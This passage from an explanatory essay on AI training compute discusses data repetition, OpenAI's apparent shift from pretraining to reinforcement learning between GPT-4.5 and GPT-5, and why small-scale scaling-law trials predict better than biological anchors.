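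The supply of text also matters. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as using new text, but that further repetition helps less and less. A developer who runs short of text may do better with a larger model than the rule recommends.

### Why GPT-5 took less training than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025. GPT-5 followed in August, and Epoch AI estimates that it took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found that it could gain more from reinforcement learning after pretraining than from another increase in pretraining.

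OpenAI has not published the internal comparison behind that decision, but it had published results that supported it. In September 2024 it reported that the mathematics scores of o1, its first reasoning model, kept rising with more reinforcement learning and with longer reasoning. It then used about ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1 and reported that performance was still improving. When GPT-4.5 came out, OpenAI reported that it solved 37 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition, against 87 percent for o3-mini, a much smaller reasoning model. On a test of fixing real software faults, the scores were 38 and 61 percent. GPT-4.5 did better on tests of factual knowledge and on a collection of freelance programming jobs, so the evidence favoured reasoning more for some kinds of work than for others.

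Reinforcement learning also took little extra computing to scale up at first, because developers had done so little of it. Suppose it takes 1 percent as much computing as pretraining. A tenfold increase then adds about 9 percent to the total, while a tenfold increase in pretraining multiplies the total by almost ten. The next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds 90 percent of a pretraining run, and the one after that adds as much computing as nine pretraining runs. The advantage was therefore bound to be temporary. The loss records suggest that OpenAI made large gains in pretraining again in 2026.

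OpenAI had considerations besides training costs. It charged $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5 and $10 for GPT-5. It was short of chips when it released GPT-4.5, and it had competitors. But its main evidence seems to have been how much each kind of training had improved its recent models. An estimate of the brain's computing power would not have helped it choose, because both options were ways of training the same sort of network.

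### Why small trials do better than biology

Scaling laws and biological anchors both rely on extrapolation, which can cover a very long range for scaling laws. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The prediction worked because the small models used nearly the same method as the large one and OpenAI measured the same quantity in both. Using a biological anchor requires assuming that a count of spikes or synapses corresponds to some number of FLOP, and that a network will use those FLOP about as well as a brain does. No one has yet shown how to make that conversion by comparing a series of small brains with small networks.

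Researchers can also find errors in a scaling law sooner than errors in an estimate of the brain's compute. DeepMind corrected the 2020 rule within about two years by training more models, and the error had raised the compute needed by a factor of two or three. Carlsmith's range for the brain's compute spans a factor of 10,000, and researchers cannot narrow it the same way, because they cannot build brains of several sizes and test them.

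These successes have mostly been in deciding how to spend money within one approach. Buyers also care about more than a model's loss. OpenAI could use smaller models to predict GPT-4's success on many programming problems, but on one reasoning test, smaller models had done worse as they got larger, and GPT-4 reversed that trend.

Small trials can also compare approaches if researchers run each at several sizes. Kaplan's group did this in 2020 and found that LSTMs predicted words near the start of a text as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later words. Such comparisons need very precise measurements. Suppose that at a small scale method B has 20 percent more avoidable loss (loss above the minimum that any method could reach) than method A. As computing grows, A's avoidable loss falls with an exponent of 0.05 and B's with an estimated exponent of 0.07. At those rates, B will overtake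 A after a 9,100-fold increase in computing. If B's true exponent is 0.08, it needs only a 440-fold increase, and if it is 0.06, an 80-million-fold one. A funder who finds two methods this close can pay for a larger trial of each to see whether the gap is shrinking at the expected rate, which costs far less than a full-sized run.
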